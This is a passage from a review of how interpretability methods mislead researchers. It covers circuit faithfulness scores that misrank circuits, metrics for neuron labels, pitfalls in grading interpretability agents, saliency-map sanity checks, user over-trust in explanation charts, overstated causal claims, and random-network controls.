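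*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used this benchmark, ranks circuit methods by the area under the faithfulness curve. In a second track, entrants had to locate a variable, and the test was whether changing it altered the model's behaviour as expected. Methods that used non-linear functions or small neural networks improved substantially on this track. That may be real progress, since some variables may not lie along straight directions. But Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can also score perfectly on networks with random weights, so the score would need a random-network control before it counted as evidence about the model.

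### When the better circuit scores lower

Researchers usually improve circuits by searching for higher faithfulness scores, which helps only if better circuits score higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness as the KL divergence between the isolated circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They compared this score mostly with the share of new prompts on which the isolated circuit gave the same answer as the model.

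Geng and colleagues ran four automated discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness agreed less with the model. A score unrelated to agreement would rank about half the pairs wrongly, so faithfulness is informative but far from reliable.

Most of these reversals were small. On average, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model on only about one to two percentage points fewer answers. Each test used 100 prompts with three replacements apiece, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of the reversals may therefore be noise, but others clearly are not. In a separate experiment with hand-edited circuits on the same four tasks, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model on at least five percentage points fewer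 answers in 333 of 2,879 reversals.

The errors were much worse when the researchers replaced components outside the circuit with zeros. On a task that requires completing a year with a later one, the reversal rate for edited circuits rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 points worse. However, the comparison measure always used activations from other prompts. By Miller and colleagues' argument, the zero-based score partly measured performance on a different task, so it is not surprising that the two rankings disagreed.

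Changing the metric reduced reversals only slightly. They occurred in 18.0% of the pretrained-model pairs with KL divergence, 17.6% with probability difference, and 16.4% with logit difference. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, all three metrics scored the worse circuit higher. Judging by this test of replacing one ingredient at a time, much of the error comes from the intervention. It gives the circuit's components inputs they would never receive in the intact model, and a circuit can score well because it still works on those inputs.

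To check this, Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals to both circuits in each of 100 misranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals per pair, which makes success easier, but they also required the same set to work on new prompts. Restoring most of the signals makes either circuit resemble the full model, so the stronger evidence is the 60 pairs in which restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

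### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label for a neuron or dictionary feature is a prediction about which inputs activate it. To score a label, researchers record for each input whether the neuron or feature is active and whether the label applies, then compare the two lists. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that 19 existing evaluation methods fit this scheme, although they look very different.

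One example is a neuron that is active only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the share of the pictures that activate the neuron that the label covers. *Precision* is the share of the pictures covered by the label that activate the neuron. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and are covered by the label, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions.

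| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The most common way to test a neuron's label is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, which doesn't penalize a label for being too broad. If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" would pass perfectly. Precision alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't penalize a label that is too narrow, such as "cat".

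Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. One randomly removes half of the inputs that a neuron's correct label covers, and the other adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many. Both changes make the label worse, so a sound metric's score should fall each time. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on neurons from image and language models.

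| Metric | Score fell when half the label was missing | Score fell when the label was twice as broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

AUC is the probability that the label fits a random activating input better than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. The F1-score combines precision and recall. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve were the only five of the 18 metrics to pass both checks, including a version on idealised neurons.

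Most failures happened because neurons are often active on very few inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 100,000, and a label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label's accuracy is still 99.99%, because it is right about almost all of the inputs where the neuron is inactive. Its F1-score is 0.67, compared with 1 for a label that covers only the 10 active inputs.

Correlation is a sound metric, but it fails when researchers choose the inputs badly. In two 2023 studies of language models, Bills and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues saved money by scoring labels on a mixture of highly activating and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues' version used 25 of each. If the inputs that a label wrongly includes make up 0.1% of the data, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of them will appear among 25 random ones, so the overly broad label usually scores as well as the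 correct one.

A similar weakness may affect the labels that Paulo and colleagues scored on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. On a balanced sample, ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which fell in only 53.7% of cases where the label was too broad. The broader label that scored higher for the "buffers" feature may therefore be somewhat too broad. Testing it on passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature would show whether it is.

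A good metric must pass the sanity checks, but passing them is not enough. A second test used neurons whose true concepts the researchers knew, and measured how well each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while recall scored 0.67. Precision scored 0.80 despite having failed a sanity check, almost the same as F1 and IoU at 0.81. All of these metrics grade a label only as a description of inputs, so even a perfect score does not measure what the neuron does to the model's output.

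### Grading automated researchers

Language models can now run interpretability experiments themselves, and an obvious way to grade them is to check whether they reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The agent received a known circuit and made about 14 tool calls per component to run patching and other experiments. It then described each component's role and grouped components with similar roles. A second model, GPT-5, matched these descriptions to those in six published analyses.

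The agent seemed competitive with the human analyses, but so did a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered once. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the scores.

Scoring an agent by its agreement with published explanations can penalize reasonable conclusions, because the published explanations are not always right. Earlier researchers described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that rejected the description would lose marks for a reasonable conclusion. Geng and colleagues' data raise a similar doubt about published circuits. The human-identified circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, and three of the four automated methods did better on average.

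Another reason is that the models already knew the IOI circuit. When asked about it without any experimental results, Claude listed the heads by layer and number, along with their roles. During the experiments it had not mentioned recognising the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. To test how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. The scores hardly changed with moderate scrambling but dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Memory therefore does not fully explain the scores, though the agent may have relied on it when the results were partly scrambled.

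Guessing is also easy when there are few possible answers. Without running an experiment, Claude could propose a plausible algorithm for another task, tracking which object is in which box. The published analysis of the year task has only two groups of components, so a judge matching descriptions at random would be right about half the time. Scoring only the final answers also ignores the quality of the experiments. The agent designed new prompts to test its hypotheses, which the one-shot system could not do, but this did not reliably raise its score.

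Haklay and colleagues propose grading groups of attention heads without comparing them to a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. To measure the distance between two heads, they swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, separately swapped the weights that determine what it writes, and averaged the two changes in predictions. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group.

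For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the published groups 0.21 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. In four of five tasks, groups that scored higher also tended to match the published ones more closely, but in the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship. The method avoids memorised answers, but the score depends only on the grouping, so an agent could group the name movers correctly and describe them all wrongly without affecting it. Swapping weights is also an intervention, so backup heads could make two different heads look interchangeable.

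### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid relying on published findings by building a network whose mechanism they already know. The tool Tracr does this by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. Miller and colleagues used a Tracr model that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding methods on this model, and none had fully recovered the compiled circuit.

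The disagreement was over a single connection, which carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activity with that from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros breaks the program. The methods used the first kind of replacement, but the earlier researchers had used the second to define the right answer. When Miller and colleagues also used the first kind to define the answer, all three methods recovered it perfectly. So even with a planted program, someone has to decide which parts count as the circuit.

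Testing a score on models with known, planted circuits is still the clearest way to expose a bad one. InterpBench is a set of small models trained to carry out specified computations, and Geng and colleagues used ten of them. In one model, they compared the planted circuit with altered circuits of the same size, replacing activity outside each circuit with zeros. The altered circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 71.7% of pairs, although its rate of agreement with the model's answers was on average 61 percentage points lower. When they used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the altered circuit scored higher in only 1.1% of pairs. Without the planted circuit for comparison, a researcher using zeros might have mistaken the higher-scoring altered circuit for a discovery.

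Methods can also be scored more directly on a model whose circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured how reliably each method ranked the circuit's true connections above the others. No one can calculate this score for an ordinary language model, because the true connections are unknown.

The planted models are small, however, and contain only mechanisms that a person could specify in advance. Networks trained on large amounts of text may contain backups, overlapping features and partial solutions that no one thought to plant. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs of automatically discovered circuits on InterpBench and 18.0% on the pretrained models, using activations from other prompts in both cases. The tasks and circuits also differed, so model size or training may not account for the whole gap. Still,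 the error rate on planted circuits probably underestimates the error rate on the models that researchers want to understand.

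## Human inference from patterns to claims

A researcher can choose a sound metric, calculate it correctly and still draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support. Getting from a measurement to a published claim usually takes four steps. Suppose a researcher makes a saliency map to find out why an image classifier labelled a photograph "dog". She sees that the bright pixels form a shape, and names the shape "the face". She then generalises from this photograph to photographs of dogs, and finally makes the causal claim that the network recognises dogs by their faces. The map contains only the bright pixels and she inferred everything else, so she could have gone wrong at any step.

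### Maps that hardly change when the network does

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. They made maps from a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and made the maps again. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal. In some runs they randomised the weights block by block, starting from the output, until the whole network was random. In others they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged. They tested Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

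| Method | How it computes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly | Changes |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by the class score's average gradient | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs no longer match |
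| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Looks similar, but the signs no longer match |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values discarded at each step back through the network | Hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map | Hardly changes |

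The middle two methods show how a viewer can misread a map. In these maps, a positive value counts towards the class and a negative value against it. After the researchers randomised the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero with the signs included, but stayed high with the signs ignored. Viewers could still see the bird from the photograph in the maps after several blocks of weights had been randomised. Judging the same maps by signed correlation leads to the opposite conclusion, so the error comes from human inference. With guided backpropagation, the fault is in the method, because its maps barely depend on the weights.

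In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers also thought an analyst could easily accept the integrated-gradients maps as legitimate. They give the example of assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised can't have explained how the scans relate to them.

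The maps look right because they trace edges. For example, a network might slide a filter with arbitrary weights 2, −3 and 0.5 along a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. At each position, it multiplies the three pixels by the weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Its output is the sum over all positions. Where the three pixels are equal, the total is −0.5 times their brightness, so the result is zero and small changes to the pixels have no effect there. The total is positive only where the filter covers 1, 1 and 5, which gives 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5. The gradient for the eight pixels is therefore 0, 0, 2, −3, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, which is nonzero only around the edge. Not every filter isolates edges this well, but Adebayo and colleagues derived the same tendency for a two-dimensional filter and suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

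"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, and some of them looked strikingly similar. A viewer who expects the network to use the bird in a photo will see the bird's outline in the map and take it as confirmation. Multiplying the gradient by the input can mislead viewers in a related way on images of digits. The background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit appears in the map even if the gradient is noise.

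The randomisation test has weaknesses too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps made of random noise easily score well on it. The paper also argues that the test may reward a map for changing when randomising a layer has hardly affected the network's output, although a good explanation should then stay roughly the same. The test's rankings differed considerably from those obtained by covering parts of an image and measuring the effect on the output. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method. Failing it is more serious, though Adebayo and colleagues note that a map that ignores the weights might still be informative about the network's architecture. The result can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) examines several models that draw boxes around objects, and singles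 out one of them as failing with a particular saliency method.

A viewer can misread even a map that depends on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference point. Suppose a model's score is 3 × age and the person is 40. Integrated gradients credits age with 3 × (40 − reference), which is 120 if the reference is zero and 0 if it is an average age of 40. Both answers are correct, but someone who sees only the second could conclude that the model ignores age. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

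### A project that failed its own controls

Researchers can also be tempted to infer too much from patterns in language models. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) examined how models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. It began with attention maps, which show how strongly each position in a sentence attends to the others. If "Labradoodle" attends to "dog", a researcher might naturally conclude that the attention head has captured the relation.

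That reading assumes that the vector at a word's position still represents the word in later layers. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers this vector was substantially less similar to the word's original vector, because attention mixes in information from other positions. They then shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. They give no measure of how structured the maps looked, so this part of their evidence also depends on visual judgment. But it shows that a plausible-looking map is not enough to support the reading, since the same viewers would have accepted one from scrambled input.

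Their second method was property inference, which trains a small model to predict a concept's properties from its word vector. The properties came from datasets in which people had described or rated concepts. For the McRae dataset, which has 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, they scored the ten most strongly predicted properties against the listed ones. They found a ceiling for each score by predicting the properties from the properties themselves. They then repeated the analysis with shuffled properties and with random noise.

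| Dataset (score) | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling when shuffled | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled properties reached "nearly the same scores" as real ones, but the real scores in their table are about two and a half to three times as high. The table does show that the method can reach a fair fraction of its maximum score on meaningless targets, so a researcher who reports the real score of 0.25 without the shuffled score of 0.10 overstates what the word vectors contain.

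The more damaging control tested the relation under study, between a concept and its category. Replacing each concept's category with a random one lowered the McRae score only from 0.25 to 0.23. Categories are only some of the listed properties, so the score had limited room to fall. Even so, the 0.25 is weak evidence that the model knows a Labradoodle is a dog, because the score would have been almost the same if the dataset had listed it as something else.

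### Over-trust in charts

Experiments with users give some idea of how readily people accept explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used two popular interpretability tools. One fits a model in which each input's effect can be shown on its own chart. The other, SHAP, assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The models the participants examined used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

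The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted those problems in the data and watched eleven others use the interpretability tools. For example, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, and the model's predictions spiked at 38. Only four of the eleven noticed anything suspicious about age. One participant noticed that three job categories were the same but had different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

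The charts were accurate, because the model did treat 38 as a sign of high income. The participants mistakenly explained the spike away. One said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on the same altered data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

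Kaur and colleagues then ran a preregistered survey with 197 participants, after excluding unusable responses. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the inputs that mattered least appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model as equally ready for deployment. Across all the groups, only 18.3% gave it a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral. One participant who saw the rearranged charts worked out a story about education, marriage and race that made "actual sense".

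The participants hadn't built the model and had nothing to lose by approving it, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. More experienced participants were less easily misled. The study also provides little direct evidence about specialists who study neural networks, although they also often have to explain an unexpected pattern that a tool has reported correctly.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured how well people thought they could predict a system and how well they could. Their 200 crowdworkers studied a simple program that adds up a positive or negative score for each word in a restaurant review. Each participant saw 20 examples, predicted the program's answers to new sentences and filled in a six-item questionnaire about how predictable it seemed. The program ran normally for 150 participants, who saw no explanation, a heatmap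 or a bar chart, in static or interactive form. The other 50 saw no explanations, and the researchers added moderate random noise to the word scores for half of them and strong random noise for the other half.

Noise made participants significantly worse at predicting the program, but they did not report finding it significantly less predictable (p = 0.67). The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest drop in perceived predictability. Although heatmaps and bar charts showed the same importance values, participants who saw heatmaps found the program more predictable. The type of explanation had no significant effect on their accuracy. Schuff and colleagues point out that bar charts may have lowered people's confidence, rather than heatmaps raising it. The word scores are the program's actual rule, so the explanations were faithful by construction, and the difference in perceived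 predictability must come from how people read the displays.

People who found the program more predictable made somewhat better predictions in a statistical model that controlled for trust and other factors, although the simple correlation was close to zero (r = 0.05). People who trusted the program more made worse predictions. The researchers suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth might explain why participants didn't notice their own decline, but the experiment didn't test this.

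### Claims worded more strongly than their evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, using three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed for causal questions.

| Level | What it establishes | Example of evidence | Wording assigned to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Two things occur together | A probe's accuracy | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
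| Intervention | Changing one thing changes another, on average | Activation patching | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened on the same input | A test that a component was necessary | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim had a gap if its wording belonged to a higher level than its evidence. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 46.5% had no gap, 41.1% were one level too high and 12.4% were two levels too high. A typical one-level gap was a claim that heads "perform" a task, based on a patching result. A typical two-level gap was a claim that a model "encodes" a property, based on a probing result. Ravichander and colleagues had warned about this step from information a model holds to information it uses. The gap rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the short length of abstracts does not explain the gaps.

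The 53.5% total depends on how one reads a few ordinary words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode something, and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues set aside the gaps that rested only on such conventions, the total fell to 47.0%. They also scored hedged claims such as "may encode" as if the hedge weren't there. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then scored the claims again with only moderate agreement (0.56, where 1 is perfect). Humans checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. Joshi and colleagues say the figure should not be cited as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. It measures what a reader might wrongly conclude, which matters most when the reader is a policymaker who has seen only the abstract.

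Lin and Liu audited ten papers for the assumptions that would justify a causal reading. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without stating any such assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two, which kept scores and causal claims separate, were critiques of interpretability methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues. By Lin and Liu's standard, none of the ten contained a test that could have refuted its assumptions, though three partly checked how sensitive their results were.

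Lin and Liu's second audit covered 30 papers with two coders, and again found no section devoted to assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed on whether assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of papers. Lin and Liu attribute this to papers not stating their assumptions clearly, but an unclear coding rule would also lower agreement.

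Papers that attribute behaviour to single dictionary features assume that the dictionary has recovered the network's own features. According to Lin and Liu, several did so without saying it. Leask and colleagues later inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that the smaller one lacked about a third of them. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known what to test. Lin and Liu want each causal paper to state its assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Sarpong and Commey propose a similar ten-item checklist for saliency methods.

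### Many features examined, a few shown

Careful reading and modest wording don't help much if the researcher picked the example from a large pool. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, none of which has anything to do with deception, and a researcher tests each one for a link with deceptive text at the usual 5% threshold. On average, 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 of them will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the number will usually fall between about 36 and 64. A paper that shows the five strongest will look convincing to a reader who doesn't know about the other 995.

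Suppose that 20 of 1,000 features track deception, and that the test detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The researcher would find about 16 real features and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the 65 would be real. Testing those 65 again on fresh data would leave about 13 real features and two or three false ones.

Joshi and colleagues note that chance findings are a familiar problem when testing many hypotheses in high-dimensional data, and cite the dead salmon study, in which uncorrected fMRI analysis showed apparent brain activity in a dead fish. Interpretability researchers often select patterns by eye, so there is no statistical threshold to correct. Bolukbasi and colleagues' two annotators both saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets of sentences. At that rate, 1,000 meaningless features would yield about 140 that two people found meaningful. Researchers also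 choose among layers, prompts and metrics. Twelve layers, four prompt templates and three metrics give 144 analyses, of which about seven should pass a 5% test by chance.

There seems to be no good count of how often interpretability papers choose their best examples to present. Researchers can make this easy to check by reporting how many features they examined and showing some randomly chosen ones next to the best. Retesting on new data removes chance findings, but not a bias that the new data share with the old, such as the answer-letter bias in Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets.

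### The case for intuition

Looking for patterns is often the only way researchers can decide what to test. For example, someone had to suspect that a sentiment direction existed before looking for one. A loose search followed by a retest can also find more real features than a single strict test. The standard correction for 1,000 tests lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.005%, which almost eliminates false positives. But if a real feature has an 80% chance of passing at 5%, it has only about a 10% chance at the stricter threshold, assuming a normally distributed test statistic. Of 20 real features, the researcher would then find about two, compared with about 13 from a loose search and a retest.

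Joshi and colleagues accept that evidence which may not generalise "might suffice for exploration". They also discuss a more ambitious defence by Nanda and colleagues, who argue that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. On that view, a hunch that leads to a successful intervention is useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. This seems right for a safety monitor, which has to work on cases nobody has tried. It matters less for someone who only wants to find faulty training data, who can check the data directly.

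Visual judgment can also expose an illusion if people have the right comparison. Adebayo and colleagues' most persuasive evidence is a row of pictures in which the guided backpropagation map stays the same while the network's weights are progressively randomized. Readers can see the problem without calculating a correlation. Kaur and colleagues' participants had no such comparison, and most of those who rated the model ready for deployment relied on intuition from past projects. They used that intuition to decide that no further checking was necessary, rather than to generate hypotheses.

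The defence therefore works best when researchers say which of their claims are hunches. Joshi and colleagues scored 99 claims as worded too strongly, and the annotator had flagged an explicit hedge in only three of them. Some of the other papers may have qualified their claims elsewhere, but someone who reads only the abstract would not know which findings rest solely on a researcher's impression of a pattern.

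## Which kinds of illusion recur across methods, and whether they share a cause

Probes, patches, sparse dictionaries and saliency maps work very differently, but researchers have made some of the same mistakes with them. The table gives one example of each of the five sources of error for each method. Steering counts as patching, and naming a unit from its top images counts as visualization.

| Source | Probing | Patching | Dictionary learning | Visualization |
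|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Empty | Makelov and colleagues: a patch works through an unused pathway in GPT-2 small | Lamsiyah and colleagues: editing one entry also deletes the reconstruction error | *Don't trust your eyes*: optimised images take a different route from photographs |
| Data | Tigges and colleagues: a sentiment direction from one film template works far less well on real reviews | Nainani and colleagues: the IOI circuit's procedure fails when both names repeat | Kissane and colleagues: a dictionary trained on web text has no clear refusal entry | Oikarinen and Weng: neuron 136 looks like a skiing detector in its top images |
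| Stand-in model | Hewitt and Liang: a large probe learns random word tags | Sutter and colleagues: a flexible map finds name order in random networks | Lamsiyah and colleagues: one entry absorbs part of another feature | Adebayo and colleagues: guided backpropagation barely depends on the weights |
| Metric | Hewitt and Liang: accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's layers in opposite orders | Zhang and Nanda: probability hides a head that the logit difference detects | Korznikov and colleagues: 67% explained variance with almost no true features recovered | *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*: maps of pure noise score well |
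| Human inference | Ravichander and colleagues: a probe finds information that the task doesn't need | Hase and colleagues: a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored | Leask and colleagues: entries that look like the network's own features depend on dictionary size | Kaur and colleagues: users find reasons for charts with rearranged labels |

One cell is empty because a plain probe only reads activations, so it can't push the network into an unusual state. The problem does arise when researchers test a probe by deleting what it found, as Elazar and colleagues did when they removed nearly all of BERT's dimensions to erase one grammatical property.

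The rows for data and human inference contain an experiment for every method, so sampling too narrowly or claiming more than was measured can mislead researchers using any of these tools. Unnatural states are mainly a problem for patching, steering and synthetic images. Dictionary learning appears in the intervention row only because researchers edit entries and put the result back into the network, which is a form of patching.

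A filled cell means that somebody has described the problem, but nobody seems to have counted how often each problem occurs. The evidence is also uneven. Four of the five cases under patching come from the IOI task, and the harm from deleting the reconstruction error is inferred more from how the edit works than from measurements of published results. Kaur and colleagues' participants looked at a model of census incomes, so that cell is only indirect evidence about neural networks. Saliency maps fit awkwardly under stand-in models, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes them there, as simple additive models that credit each input with a share of the output.

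### Explanations that appear in random networks

All four methods have returned explanations for random networks: probes for a random BERT, flexible alignment maps for random Pythia models, dictionaries for Heap and colleagues' random transformers, and saliency maps for Adebayo and colleagues' randomised classifiers. Random networks have no row in the table because they are a test rather than a source of error.

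The reasons differ by method. Much of the structure found with probes, dictionaries and saliency maps comes from the input, but a flexible alignment map can itself supply the structure.

Some searches find no false features in networks with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the raw dimensions of language models for readable features, then repeats the search on copies with random weights. In the random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the score of 0.75 that counted as a discovery, where 0.5 is chance. In the random copy of Mistral 7B, 11 did. A separate search without labels found a single feature in that copy, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding" and had no recognisable meaning. The random copies still scored between 0.60 and 0.68 overall, against 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models. The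 study attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input words that survive random layers. It used one random start for the control, so the difference between models may be partly due to chance.

Whether a control shows a gap can also depend on the test. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that dictionaries with frozen random directions do markedly worse than trained ones at controlling the IOI circuit through a few entries, although partly random dictionaries come close to trained ones on labelling and probing. It also reports that the random transformer scored higher than the trained one on a test of whether deleting a few entries damages a probe for one concept and spares the others.

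A random control that reproduces a result doesn't always refute the main claim. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) examines whether fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, changes a model's activations by more than the ordinary variation between training runs. The study detected such a change using a trained dictionary of 32,768 entries. When it repeated the analysis with random directions of the same number and sparsity, the change was still about 16 standard deviations outside the variation between runs. This supports the claim that fine-tuning changes activations, because the result doesn't depend on one particular dictionary. It would undermine a claim that the change was detected because of the dictionary's learned features. The control used a single random dictionary, and it can't check the parts of the analysis that need the trained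 one.

### The dead salmon and four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries to trace these failures to a common cause. Its title refers to a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis tested thousands of small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. Neuroscientists later found other problems that this correction doesn't remove. Different groups reached different conclusions from the same dataset and question. Researchers also inferred a mental process from activity in a region that takes part in many processes, much as an interpretability researcher might infer a computation from a direction that a probe can read.

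The AI version tested a random BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained a probe, and they also correlated sentiment with the main axes of variation in each layer and marked every correlation with p below 0.05. They deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons to imitate the salmon study.

The paper uses "dead salmon" only for cases like this, in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It then distinguishes four failures that researchers often group together as fragility.

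- *Estimation error* means that the result would change with another sample, random seed or setting. It includes missing corrections for multiple tests.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a straight direction and the network stores the feature in some other form.
- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
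- *A mismatch between the measure and the claim* means that the measured quantity isn't the one the claim is about, as when a researcher reports decodability as evidence of computation.

The paper calls non-identifiability the deepest of the four and later the common root cause. But it attributes the best-known example, random BERT, to estimation error combined with a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. That example is therefore not a case of the supposed root cause, and random networks and rival explanations need separate tests.

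### Testing a result against random networks

The paper's test for dead salmons works with any method that produces a score.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights, apply the same method to each one and record those scores.
3. Count the random copies that score at least as high as the trained network.
4. Calculate p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

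If none of B random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/(B + 1), its smallest possible value. With 20 copies, this is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, it is about 0.0099. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold for any number of copies. A researcher who tests many layers needs more copies. For 12 layers, the standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 copies.

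The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each. The first was sentiment in film reviews, using BERT and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer did far better than random guessing. The later layers tended to do better, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. This doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, because a probe on averaged activations may be a weak way to detect it, and failing to find a difference is poor evidence that none exists.

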